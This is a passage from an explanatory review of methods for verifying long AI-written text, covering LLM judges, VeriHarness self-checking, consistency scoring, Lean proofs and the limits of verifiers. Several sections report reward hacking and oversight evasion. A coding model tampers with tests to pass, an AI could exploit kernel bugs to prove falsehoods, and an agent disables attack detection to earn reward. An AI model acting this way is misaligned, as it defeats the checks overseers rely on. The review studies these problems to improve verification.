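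Judges still make some errors on narrow questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes judges that accept partial evidence as full compliance, or add requirements that the rubric doesn't contain. But only 16% of the errors on research tasks overlapped among three leading models, so a second judge could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

### Errors at different positions in a long answer

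*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. The models had to pick the best of four answers on most tasks and the better of two on mathematical reasoning, so guessing would score about 32% overall. The best result, 74.9%, came from a small reward model that gives each text a numerical score. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6%.

GPT-4.1's score fell to 53.1% when it had to rate each answer separately, largely because it often gave several answers the same rating. These scores warrant some caution because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the "best" answers for every task except reasoning. Chen, Dong and colleagues point out that a judge can score higher on such a test by sharing the biases of the models that chose the labels.

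A second experiment avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues took answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each. They inserted a false statement in one copy and a similar but true one at the same place in the other. In another version, they used harmful and harmless statements. There were 7,200 pairs in all.

GPT-4o became less accurate as answers grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. A small reward model was less affected by length but was better at finding errors near the end. The researchers suggest this comes from its training data, where paired texts begin with the same instruction and differ only later.

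### Three reasons for failure

A judge might miss the conflict between pages 2 and 25 of the Tarnbeck report for at least three reasons. Page 2 might be outside the judge's context window. The judge might have both pages in its window but fail to connect them. Or it might respond to the report's polished style instead of its content.

Style still affects good judges, at least on short answers. Subramanian tested judges on right and wrong answers written in both plain and elaborate styles. GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, and Haiku 5.5 was 19 points less accurate. However, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for 21 judges, so a simple preference for longer answers seems to have mostly disappeared.

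A single accuracy figure can't separate these causes. Comparing full and truncated documents measures the effect of the window, but not whether the judge uses all the text inside it. Huang and colleagues' matched copies come closest to testing that, since both copies have the same style and fit entirely in GPT-4o's window. However, a reader can recognise many of the inserted errors without reading the rest of the text.

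A better design for the Tarnbeck report would use two copies that differ in one phrase, with "third year" on page 25 of one and "ninth year" on page 25 of the other. The judge would have to choose the consistent copy under four conditions:

| What the judge reads | What a failure here would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the relevant passages | It can't work out the conflict at all |
| The full report, within its window | It doesn't use the distant passage |
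| The report with page 2 cut off | The necessary text is missing |
| The full report, with the wrong copy written more elaborately | Style influences the verdict |

Each failure is informative only if the judge succeeds under the easier conditions. For example, a judge that fails on the full report but succeeds on the short passages has trouble using context, and a larger context window wouldn't help. Moving the two passages closer together or further apart would then show how far apart they can be before the judge fails.

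Wan and Chen test part of this by planting contradictions in stories, and their results suggest that a strong current judge can connect distant passages when told what kind of conflict to look for. It is less clear that the judge would notice the same conflict while scoring a 30-page report out of ten. LongJudgeBench comes closest to testing that, but its judges all predate the second half of 2026.

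## VeriHarness: checking a model's work with the same model

It isn't obvious how a model could find anything new by checking its own report, since it may misread a table the same way it did while writing. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model that chose among its own answers got about 0% of the improvement that always choosing the best one would have brought.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, got better results by giving the model several attempts to compare and files to check them against.

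### From ten attempts to one answer

The generator works in a folder of files and produces something like a memo or a spreadsheet. It attempts each task ten times. The verifier runs on the same model and can read the task, the attempts and the source files, but not the right answers or the grading criteria.

The paper illustrates the method with three attempts at the same task, which is to find a company's revenue for the 2025 financial year according to its final report. Two attempts give 100 million US dollars and one gives 120 million US dollars. The correct answer is 120 million euros.

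1. One copy of the model, the resolver, looks for claims on which the attempts differ. It finds the two amounts and checks the version history, which shows that the 100 million comes from a draft that the final report replaced.
2. Another copy, the challenger, looks for evidence against the claims that all the attempts share. It can't see the resolver's work. All three attempts give the currency as dollars, but the details of the source file give it as euros.
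3. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the attempt with the fewest proven faults and lists the corrections it needs.
4. The same copy makes the corrections and delivers the answer with a record of the checks. Claims that the evidence didn't settle stay marked as open.

A majority vote would have given 100 million dollars, with both the amount and the currency wrong.

In theory, the resolver picks the check that should reduce its uncertainty the most, measured by entropy:

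gain = H(before the check) − expected H(after the check)

H is entropy, as in the tests on stories, but over possible answers instead of possible next tokens. In practice, the model judges the entropy informally, without calculating it.

The challenger has no rival answer to compare with a claim, so it has to guess how the claim might be wrong. It uses stored skills, which are short instruction files, some with scripts. One skill, for example, is for checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. The challenger also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.

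Both roles address common errors. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims from APEX-Agents, a collection of banking, legal and consulting tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's ten attempts agreed on 917 of them, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. Some of these may be omissions, because the analysis treats a missing answer as a value. On the other 775, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

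### Gains and costs

The main experiment used five collections of office, spreadsheet and coding tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each checked their own work. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that scores all ten attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge that compares attempts in pairs | 49.1 | 51.3 |
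| Agent that can check the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Agent that can check the files, with corrections | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, with corrections | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness chose better than every rival method on all five collections with both models, but it gained less than a third of what a perfect choice would have gained. Its largest improvement was on APEX-Agents with Opus, where the score rose from 35.8 to 47.5 after corrections.

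Choosing an attempt costs $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and making the corrections costs about three times as much. These prices include a discount for cached text. Without it, choosing would cost $5.40 with Gemini and $13.06 with Opus.

The ten attempts themselves cost much more. About 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000 in total, or roughly $4 each, so ten cost about $40. For someone who would otherwise make only one attempt, the other nine make up most of the added cost.

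### Where the advantage comes from

Zhang and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model can catch its own errors. Several attempts expose alternatives, the verifier can focus on particular claims, the files supply outside evidence, and the skills carry over experience from earlier tasks. They tested some of these by removing parts of the program:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
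| Full program | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| No resolver | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| No challenger | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| No skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Resolver and challenger share one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |

The evidence is clearest for the skills. Without them, VeriHarness scored only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than the ordinary agent that checks the files and makes corrections, so the skills account for about three quarters of its lead.

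The model can also write skills itself. In another experiment, Opus read graders' verdicts on practice tasks and revised its skills over several rounds. Starting with no skills, it gained 11.0 points on new APEX-Agents tasks and 5.7 on new spreadsheet tasks. The skills partly explain how a model can catch its own errors, because they contain knowledge from people or graders that the generator didn't have.

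The evidence that exposing alternatives helps is good but indirect. Removing the resolver lowered the score by about 3.5 points, more than any other change, but it also removed the resolver's file checks. On APEX-Agents with Opus, choosing an attempt raised the score by 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed and only 0.6 when they agreed. This is expected, since choosing among ten equivalent answers can't help much. Running VeriHarness on a single attempt would be a better test.

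Focused checking seems to help a little. Putting the resolver and challenger in one context lowered the score by 0.8 points on average, with a drop on every collection for both models.

Outside evidence has the weakest support, because no test removed only the files. The agent that could check the files beat the judge that scored all ten attempts by 2.1 points with Gemini and 1.0 with Opus. But the judge that compared attempts in pairs did almost as well as the agent, even though it opened no files. Some errors, like the wrong currency, are impossible to find without the source, but the experiments don't measure how much such cases contribute.

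### Scoring claims by how often they recur

A simpler way to use several attempts is to score each claim by how often the others support it. The program samples m more responses to the same prompt and calculates:

score(c) = (1/m) × Σ p(response j supports claim c), for j from 1 to m

A small model estimates each probability p. If four of the five other reports clearly state that Tarnbeck won the Hull contract in 2019 and the fifth doesn't mention it, the claim scores about 0.8. A low score suggests an error.

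In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues compared scores of this kind on short responses from five models, with averages of 80 to 156 words. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The ranges below cover the five models:

| | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that support the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
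| Position in a graph of claims and responses | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Consistency of answers to a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The graph method needed three times as many comparisons as the simple share and was never more than 0.01 better. The question method did badly partly because many questions have several right answers. For example, the answer to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" could correctly be "comedian" one time and "actor" the next.

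A program can also use the scores to remove doubtful claims. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. In a text with 100 claims, that would remove about 23 wrong claims, but also about 27 correct ones.

The number of extra tokens written is the number of samples times the length of the text. Five samples are usually enough, since using more improved the results by less than 0.01. For the 20,000-token Tarnbeck report, five samples add 100,000 tokens of writing. Checking its 300 claims against each sample takes 5 × 300 = 1,500 comparisons. If each comparison requires reading a whole report, that adds 30 million tokens of reading, and this amount quadruples when the report's length doubles.

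Scores like these may also be less reliable for long reports. Good 30-page reports can include different details, so a true claim might score low only because the other reports left it out.

### Errors that every attempt makes

Comparing attempts can't reveal an error that all of them share. If ten Tarnbeck reports all give 2011 as the founding year and call 2019 the company's third year, they agree with each other even though each one contradicts itself.

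Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this problem on trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong, and separated the errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied. On the measure used in the table above, a score based on variation between samples reached 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors. For the repeated errors it reached only 0.36 to 0.54, about the level of guessing or worse.

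Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so the frequencies may have changed, but a score based on variation will always miss errors that a model repeats.

VeriHarness's challenger fixes part of the problem. With the resolver switched off, the program still beat a single attempt by 2.8 points with Gemini and 3.0 points with Opus. On APEX-Agents, the challenger never rejected a claim that every attempt got right.

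Zhang and colleagues don't report what fraction of the shared errors the challenger caught, but they did study the ones it missed. In about 70% of these, the challenger had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step. Recalculating a figure the way the generator did can also repeat the generator's mistake. The skills that Opus developed for APEX-Agents and for spreadsheets both include a warning against treating a matching recalculation as confirmation.

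Using a different model as the verifier might catch more shared errors. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model repeated a Qwen model's error on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model made the same error every time. In *LLMs as a Jury*, selecting answers by agreement between different models was more accurate than selecting them by agreement between samples from one model or by a single model's own judgement, by up to 20 points on a mathematics competition.

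Different models can still share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so models are more likely to agree on one than they would be in free text.

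### Is code now harder to check than to write?

VeriHarness checks models that aren't learning from its verdicts. Checking is harder during training because the generator adapts to its verifier. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that for coding agents, reliably checking a solution has become harder than producing one, partly because tests and judges cover only part of what a user wants.

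The paper's strongest evidence comes from training a model to fix bugs in real software, with a reward whenever its fix passed the tests. Some attempts passed by looking up the original fix or by tampering with the tests. The researchers added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. These are averages over three collections of tasks, with the first row calculated from the other two:

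| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The model trained without the monitor scored higher on the tests, but about 40% of its passes were suspicious. However, the same monitor both penalised cheating and measured it. Any trick it missed would count as a clean pass, so the real rate of cheating may be higher than the measured 0.6%, although the researchers kept adding new tricks to the monitor's list during training.

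When a judge scored web pages from only their code and screenshots, models also learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that clicked through the working pages avoided this and led to better results.

Users can also verify a model's work, but they rarely say when it is right. In conversations between engineers and a coding assistant, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. A model trained on this feedback to avoid criticised behaviour scored 28.1% on an internal software test, compared with 14.8% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

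The Qwen Team had agents choose the best of up to four versions of a whole program, and judged their choices against the original project's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. Some agents read the code without running it, or fixed its bugs before scoring it. More detailed instructions helped up to a point, but the longest instructions lowered one model's accuracy from 67.4% to 59.6%.

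Training on examples that an evaluator had approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples. Training longer on all the examples, about twice as many, gave 24.8.

These experiments show that verifiers make many mistakes and that training can exploit those mistakes. They don't compare the difficulty of writing and checking on the same tasks, so they don't establish the claim that checking is now harder than writing. They do support the paper's more practical conclusion that developers have to keep improving the verifier as the generator improves.

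Coding agents can still benefit from a few well-timed checks. In a preliminary test for *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent that checked only its final steps (about 4% of the total) solved 76.6% of its tasks at 1.29 times the usual cost. Checking at regular intervals did not bring the same benefit.

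## Lean: a simple program that checks very long proofs

A language model checking a text can overlook or misread a passage. Mathematicians use a different kind of verifier in the proof language Lean, where a small fixed program, the *kernel*, checks every step of a proof by the same short list of rules.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and they translated it into Lean the next day. The conjecture is, roughly, that a wave averaged over a stretch of time is smoother than it can be at its worst instant. For example, ripples that run inward from a ring pile up into a peak at the centre, but only for an instant. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version on 26 October, along with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

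Checking a difficult proof by hand takes much longer. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). The first version, from 1993, contained an error.

### How the kernel checks a proof

Three of the claims about the party in the QXR case make a proof short enough to follow: Bo came, if Bo came then Ann came, and Ann stayed away. In Lean, a proof that they contradict one another looks like this:

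```
theorem clash (Bo Ann : Prop)
    (h1 : Bo) (h2 : Bo → Ann) (h3 : ¬Ann) : False :=
  h3 (h2 h1)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It names two propositions, "Bo came" and "Ann came", then lists three assumptions and gives the conclusion, `False`, which stands for a contradiction. The last line is the proof. The kernel works through it from the inside out:

| Part of the proof | What the kernel checks | What the part proves |
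|---|---|---|
| `h1` | It is one of the listed assumptions | Bo came |
| `h2 h1` | `h2` needs a proof that Bo came, and `h1` is one | Ann came |
| `h3 (h2 h1)` | `h3` turns any proof that Ann came into a contradiction, and `h2 h1` is such a proof | `False` |

The result matches the stated conclusion, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the last line were `h3 h1`, the kernel would reject it, because `h3` needs a proof about Ann and `h1` is about Bo. The kernel rejects the whole proof if any step fails, even if that step is nearly right.

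The rule this example uses most combines a proof of "if P then Q" with a proof of P to give a proof of Q. Another lets a proof assume P temporarily, reach Q, and conclude "if P then Q". Others replace a name with its definition or carry out a calculation. The full list also covers numbers, sets and other objects, but it is short enough that people have written independent versions of the kernel.

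Lean users rarely write long proofs in this form. They mostly write commands called tactics, which run other programs that search for the steps. Those programs can have bugs, and a language model that writes the commands can get the mathematics wrong, but the kernel still checks every resulting step.

### Why it works for millions of lines

Each step in a Lean proof has to name every assumption and earlier result that it uses. The kernel looks up those items and can ignore the other million lines, with no surrounding prose to interpret. In the Tarnbeck report, by contrast, the meaning of "the company" on page 25 may depend on a name on page 23.

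The kernel also checks each result only once. A later proof can use `clash` for the party's other guest, Cy, with `clash Bo Cy k1 k2 k3`, where the last three names stand for the matching assumptions about Bo and Cy. The kernel confirms that these assumptions fit, without rechecking the proof of `clash`.

Lean also doesn't have to compare theorems in pairs, because they all follow from the same few axioms, the starting assumptions of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, no two theorems can contradict each other. The work therefore grows with the total length of the proofs, not with the square of that length.

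An internal Anthropic model wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is more than 13.4 million lines long, as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). At ten tokens a line, that is more than 134 million tokens, or over 134 times the size of a million-token context window. The new proof covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, but an earlier Lean proof already covered the smaller odd primes.

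When Buzzard tried to compile the code, which means running both the tactics and the kernel, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The rules are simple, but applying them millions of times takes a lot of computing.

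A short proof can also take a long time to check if one step requires a long calculation. Lean can prove that two expressions are equal by calculating both, so a one-line proof about the sum of the first billion whole numbers could take the kernel hours to check. A command called `native_decide` runs such calculations as compiled code, which is faster, but then the result depends on much more software than the kernel. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) adds that complicated proofs can make checkers of this kind use vast amounts of memory.

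### Loopholes and bugs

A Lean file can compile without proving anything. The placeholder `sorry` makes Lean accept a missing proof, and an author can also declare a convenient new axiom. Both are easy to find by searching the code or by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, reports that the main files in one release of ten results contained no `sorry`, no new axioms and no `native_decide`.

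Bugs in the kernel are more serious. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false, though he saw no sign of that in the 17.4-million-line Lean proof he was writing about. Rechecking a proof with an independently written kernel reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to get past both kernels. Buzzard rechecked the Fermat proof with a separate program called comparator.

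The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust it than its record, which is good but covers only a few months. Aaronson writes that by 20 November 2026 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The three papers withdrawn by mid-November all came from the other 55%. But if Lean made no difference, three random withdrawals would all come from that group about 17% of the time, and these three resulted from a sign error, so they may not be independent.

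### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that the proof proves the statement written in Lean, but it can't check that this statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes all the proofs.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how easily a theorem can be mistranslated into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious translation lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the translated statement is false.

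People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, mathematicians had already proved the local smoothing conjecture for waves in two dimensions, so a formal statement that accidentally covered only that case would lead to a correct proof of an old result. Contradictory assumptions are worse still. The assumptions of `clash` can't all be true, and in Lean, as in ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If a theorem contained such assumptions by mistake, the kernel would accept its proof, but the proof wouldn't show that the conclusion is true.

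A valid proof can accompany a claim that it doesn't establish, as OpenAI's October release shows. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, so this was an incomplete formalisation and not a mistranslation. Still, a reader who saw only that the code compiled could have believed that Lean had checked the conjecture.

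The statements themselves can be long. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

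He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. If a wrong definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the theorem would still be true if a wrong definition had added something extra to the list, so the proof would not reveal that mistake.

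Checking translations takes expert time, and the experts are behind. Four days after OpenAI's release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the papers still hadn't been through the tests that Xena recommends. Language models could compare the two versions, but the check would then depend again on a verifier that can misread.

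Models seem to have improved quickly at translation. In May 2026, Meta published a formalisation of 26 textbooks that was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI. By November, independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's work. While formalising the classification, Axiom also found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

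### How much longer a formal proof is

The 13.4 million lines of the Fermat proof cover much more than Wiles's 129-page paper, which relies on many earlier results, because the Lean version had to prove most of those too. Buzzard puts the literature it covers at "thousands of pages". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 pages of 40 lines each, the formal proof is roughly 70 to 170 times as long as that literature. A swarm of AI agents wrote the code in 11 days, and a person who cared about brevity could probably write a shorter proof.

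Verifying software has required similar extra work. The engineers who proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote more than 20 times as many lines of proof as of program code. According to Langley, they spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program.

AI has reduced the labour of formalising proofs much more than it has reduced their length. Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise part of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, along with other work. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise a complete proof in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Liehr and colleagues give a basic set of prompts for formalising papers of up to 150 pages, provided the papers rely only on their own arguments and on results in Mathlib. A proof's length matters less if a model writes it and nobody has to read it, although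 somebody still has to store it and run the kernel on it.

### Which other texts could take this form

Computer code is the best candidate for formal proof because it already has an exact meaning. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. But the proof needs a specification, which can be wrong in the same way as a mathematical statement. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the kernel would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

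Arithmetic is even easier to check and doesn't require Lean. A short script can test whether the balances in a financial report add up. A script can also check records with fixed fields, such as dates of birth, prices or the eye colours of characters in a novel, by comparing two values for the same field without interpreting any prose.

The contradiction in the Tarnbeck report would fit into three lines:

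founded = 2011

contract = 2019

founded + 2 ≤ contract ≤ founded + 3

The third line translates "in its third year". A company founded late in 2011 would still be in its third year for most of 2014, so the translation has to allow both 2013 and 2014. Since 2019 is neither, a simple program can find the contradiction and the kernel can confirm it. If the translator had taken the phrase to mean only "at least two years old", the translation would have no upper limit and the three lines would be consistent.

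Much of an ordinary report can't be translated into Lean, because phrases such as "a windfall" and "the most promising approach" have no agreed definition. Even when a claim can be translated, Lean can't establish a fact such as Tarnbeck beginning in 2011, because the date doesn't follow from any axiom. The report's facts would all enter as assumptions, so the guarantee that theorems never contradict one another wouldn't apply to them. Another program would have to search for conflicts, which can be hard in the worst case. Whoever translates the report also has to work out from the rest of it which company page 25 refers to, so understanding context becomes the translator's job instead of the checker's.

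## The argument that a verifier must model context as well as the generator

VeriScore can miss the contradiction in the Tarnbeck report because it never compares pages 2 and 25. Failures like this suggest a general argument that a verifier has to keep track of a text at least as well as the model that wrote it:

1. Whether a passage is right can depend on text far away from it.
2. If a verifier doesn't represent the link between two passages, it gives the same verdict to a text where they agree and to one where they conflict.
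3. A generator can make a mistake on any link that its text relies on.
4. So a verifier that is to catch every mistake must represent every link the generator relies on.

A verifier represents a link between two passages if its verdict can depend on how they fit together. The Tarnbeck dates are an example of the first premise, but the second needs a proof.

### Proving the second premise

Imagine four versions of the Tarnbeck report that differ only in two places:

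| | Founding year on page 2 | Tarnbeck's age in 2019, on page 25 | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2011 | in its ninth year | Consistent |
| B | 2016 | in its third year | Consistent |
| C | 2011 | in its third year | Contradictory |
| D | 2016 | in its ninth year | Contradictory |

A verifier reads the report through a window too short to hold both pages, and it passes the report if it passes every window. Each window in version C also occurs in a consistent version, since those with page 2 match A and those with page 25 match B. So a verifier that passes A and B must also pass C, and the same reasoning applies to D.

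The verifier could avoid this by carrying notes from one window to the next. The note "founded in 2011" would be enough here, but the verifier has to choose its notes before it reaches page 25. Suppose the first 24 pages answer 300 independent yes-or-no questions, and page 25 might contradict any of the answers. If two sets of answers that differed on some question led to the same notes, a page 25 that answered that question would fit one set and contradict the other, but the verifier would give both reports the same verdict. A verifier that can't go back and reread therefore needs different notes for each of the 2^300 possible sets, which takes 300 bits, as many as it takes to record every answer.

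The proof shows that such a verifier fails on some texts, but not how often. Suppose a 10,000-token window slides over a text of 100,000 tokens, and the two halves of a contradiction are at random places. If w is the window's share of the text, here 0.1, the chance that some window contains both halves is:

1 − (1 − w)² = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

The window has to move one token at a time to reach even 19%. Larger steps cost less but find fewer contradictions:

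| Method | Contradictions with both halves in one prompt | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Windows side by side | 10% | 100,000 |
| Windows that overlap by half | 14.5% | 190,000 |
| Window that moves one token at a time | 19% | 900 million |
| Every pair of 5,000-token parts | 100% | 1.9 million |

The last row is the method from the ConStory-Checker case, which uses the same window size but selects the window's contents differently. For a conflict among three claims, like those in the QXR case, the chance that one sliding window contains all three is 3w² − 2w³, or 2.8%.

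Training a generator against a verifier can make the remaining errors harder to catch. If the generator makes 100 contradictions and the sliding-window verifier can catch 19, training may remove those 19 and leave the other 81. The verifier would then report no errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about research by AI agents. If training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes are mostly the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

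### Informed oversight

An older form of the argument is about training AI agents. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it as the problem of informed oversight. An overseer rewards an agent's actions, and training makes the rewarded actions more common. If the overseer can't tell a good action from a bad one, it has to reward both equally.

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives two examples in which an overseer can't properly evaluate an agent's output, even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. In the first, the agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and submits part of its answer. The overseer can also solve the puzzle but may find a different solution, so it can't tell whether the agent's part belongs to any full solution. In the second, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. It can't detect the messages, so it gives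 every picture the same score.

Christiano later gave the example of an agent that protects a computer network and earns a reward when the network seems safe. The agent could earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. An overseer could record every bit that crosses the network and still not notice, because it doesn't know what the bits mean. The overseer could refuse to reward anything it doesn't understand, but then it would also reject good actions whose reasons are hard to discover. Christiano therefore argues that the overseer has to know the facts the agent uses, though not everything about how the agent works.

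Long texts are partly an easier case because they contain some of the context the verifier needs. The verifier can turn to page 2 of the Tarnbeck report, whereas the agent didn't hand over the rest of its Sudoku solution. But the generator of a long report may also have read hundreds of pages of sources, and the report may not mention the facts that led the generator to choose one figure over another.

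### What a writer can avoid and a checker can't

Checking can also be harder than writing, because a writer can keep to what it understands, while a checker has to handle whatever it is given. For example, anyone can multiply two prime numbers, such as 101 and 103, to get 10,403. Someone given only the result has to factor it to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. For numbers with 600 digits, the multiplication is still easy, but nobody has published a practical way to check the result.

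Similarly, a report generator can calculate Tarnbeck's growth by the one method it handles well, but a verifier that checks reports from many generators has to follow all their methods.

One reply is that the verifier can send back any passage that is too hard for it to check. Many websites similarly limit comment formatting to a few simple codes, because it is difficult to check that arbitrary web code is harmless. Sending passages back works if the generator can produce a simpler version and the verifier can recognize which passages are too hard, since it won't send back a difficult passage that it mistakes for an easy one.

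### Majumdar's dependency kernel

How much a verifier has to represent depends on how many links a text has. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes these links with a *dependency kernel*, a table with one entry for every pair of positions in the text:

K(s, t) = H(y(t) | rest) − H(y(t) | y(s), rest)

Here y(t) is the token at position t, H is entropy, and "rest" means the prompt and all the other tokens. The entry is the number of bits that token s reveals about token t when the rest is known. If two tokens are related only through a third, their entry is zero.

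A kernel is *banded* if all entries beyond a certain distance are zero, and *dense* if even distant positions depend on one another. Majumdar describes code as roughly banded, since most of its constraints are local, such as matching brackets, with a few distant links, such as calls to functions defined elsewhere. Poetry is dense because rhyme and tone connect words throughout the poem. Scientific writing has strong links within each paragraph and a few long ones between paragraphs. The Tarnbeck report probably has the same structure.

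The kernel matters for a checker that works while the generator is still writing, because the checker has only the *prefix*, the text so far. In the banded case, nearby text mostly determines whether a new token is right, so the checker can catch an error early and have it corrected. In the dense case, whether a word belongs in a poem may depend on lines not yet written. According to Majumdar, no prefix checker can judge that, which would explain why forcing a model to follow a formal grammar helps with code but not with creative writing.

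This reasoning doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the finished text, because by then every token exists. Even a prefix checker could find the contradiction in the Tarnbeck report, since page 2 is in the prefix when the generator reaches page 25.

The mathematics also supports the contrast less than the paper suggests. It uses a factor γ(L) for how much earlier errors reduce the chance of an acceptable text of L tokens, where 1 means no reduction. For constants c₁ and c₂, Majumdar derives:

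- Banded kernel: γ(L) ≥ e^(−c₁L)
- Dense kernel: γ(L) ≤ 2e^(−c₂L)

But the paper's definitions limit the extra error to 1 per token, so γ(L) is at least e^(−L/2) for every kernel. The first bound therefore holds for dense kernels too, and the two bounds don't prove that errors spread less in code than in poetry.

Majumdar illustrates the kernels with five collections of texts, but uses only 32 tokens of each, or about 24 words. This is far too short to show anything about links between distant pages. The illustration also replaces the kernel with a simpler measure, how much knowing one token helps predict another when nothing else is known.

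The two measures can give opposite results. In the night guard's log from the QXR case, the number of flips must be even. If the flips are otherwise random, any two log entries determine each other once all the others are known, so the kernel entry for each pair is one bit. When the others are unknown, any two log entries are independent, so the simpler measure gives zero for every pair.

The kernel can also miss links. If a report gives the founding year in three places and the mentions always agree, any one of them determines the other two. The kernel entry for each pair is then zero, even though a mistake in one place would create a contradiction.

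### Recognising an answer can be easier than producing it

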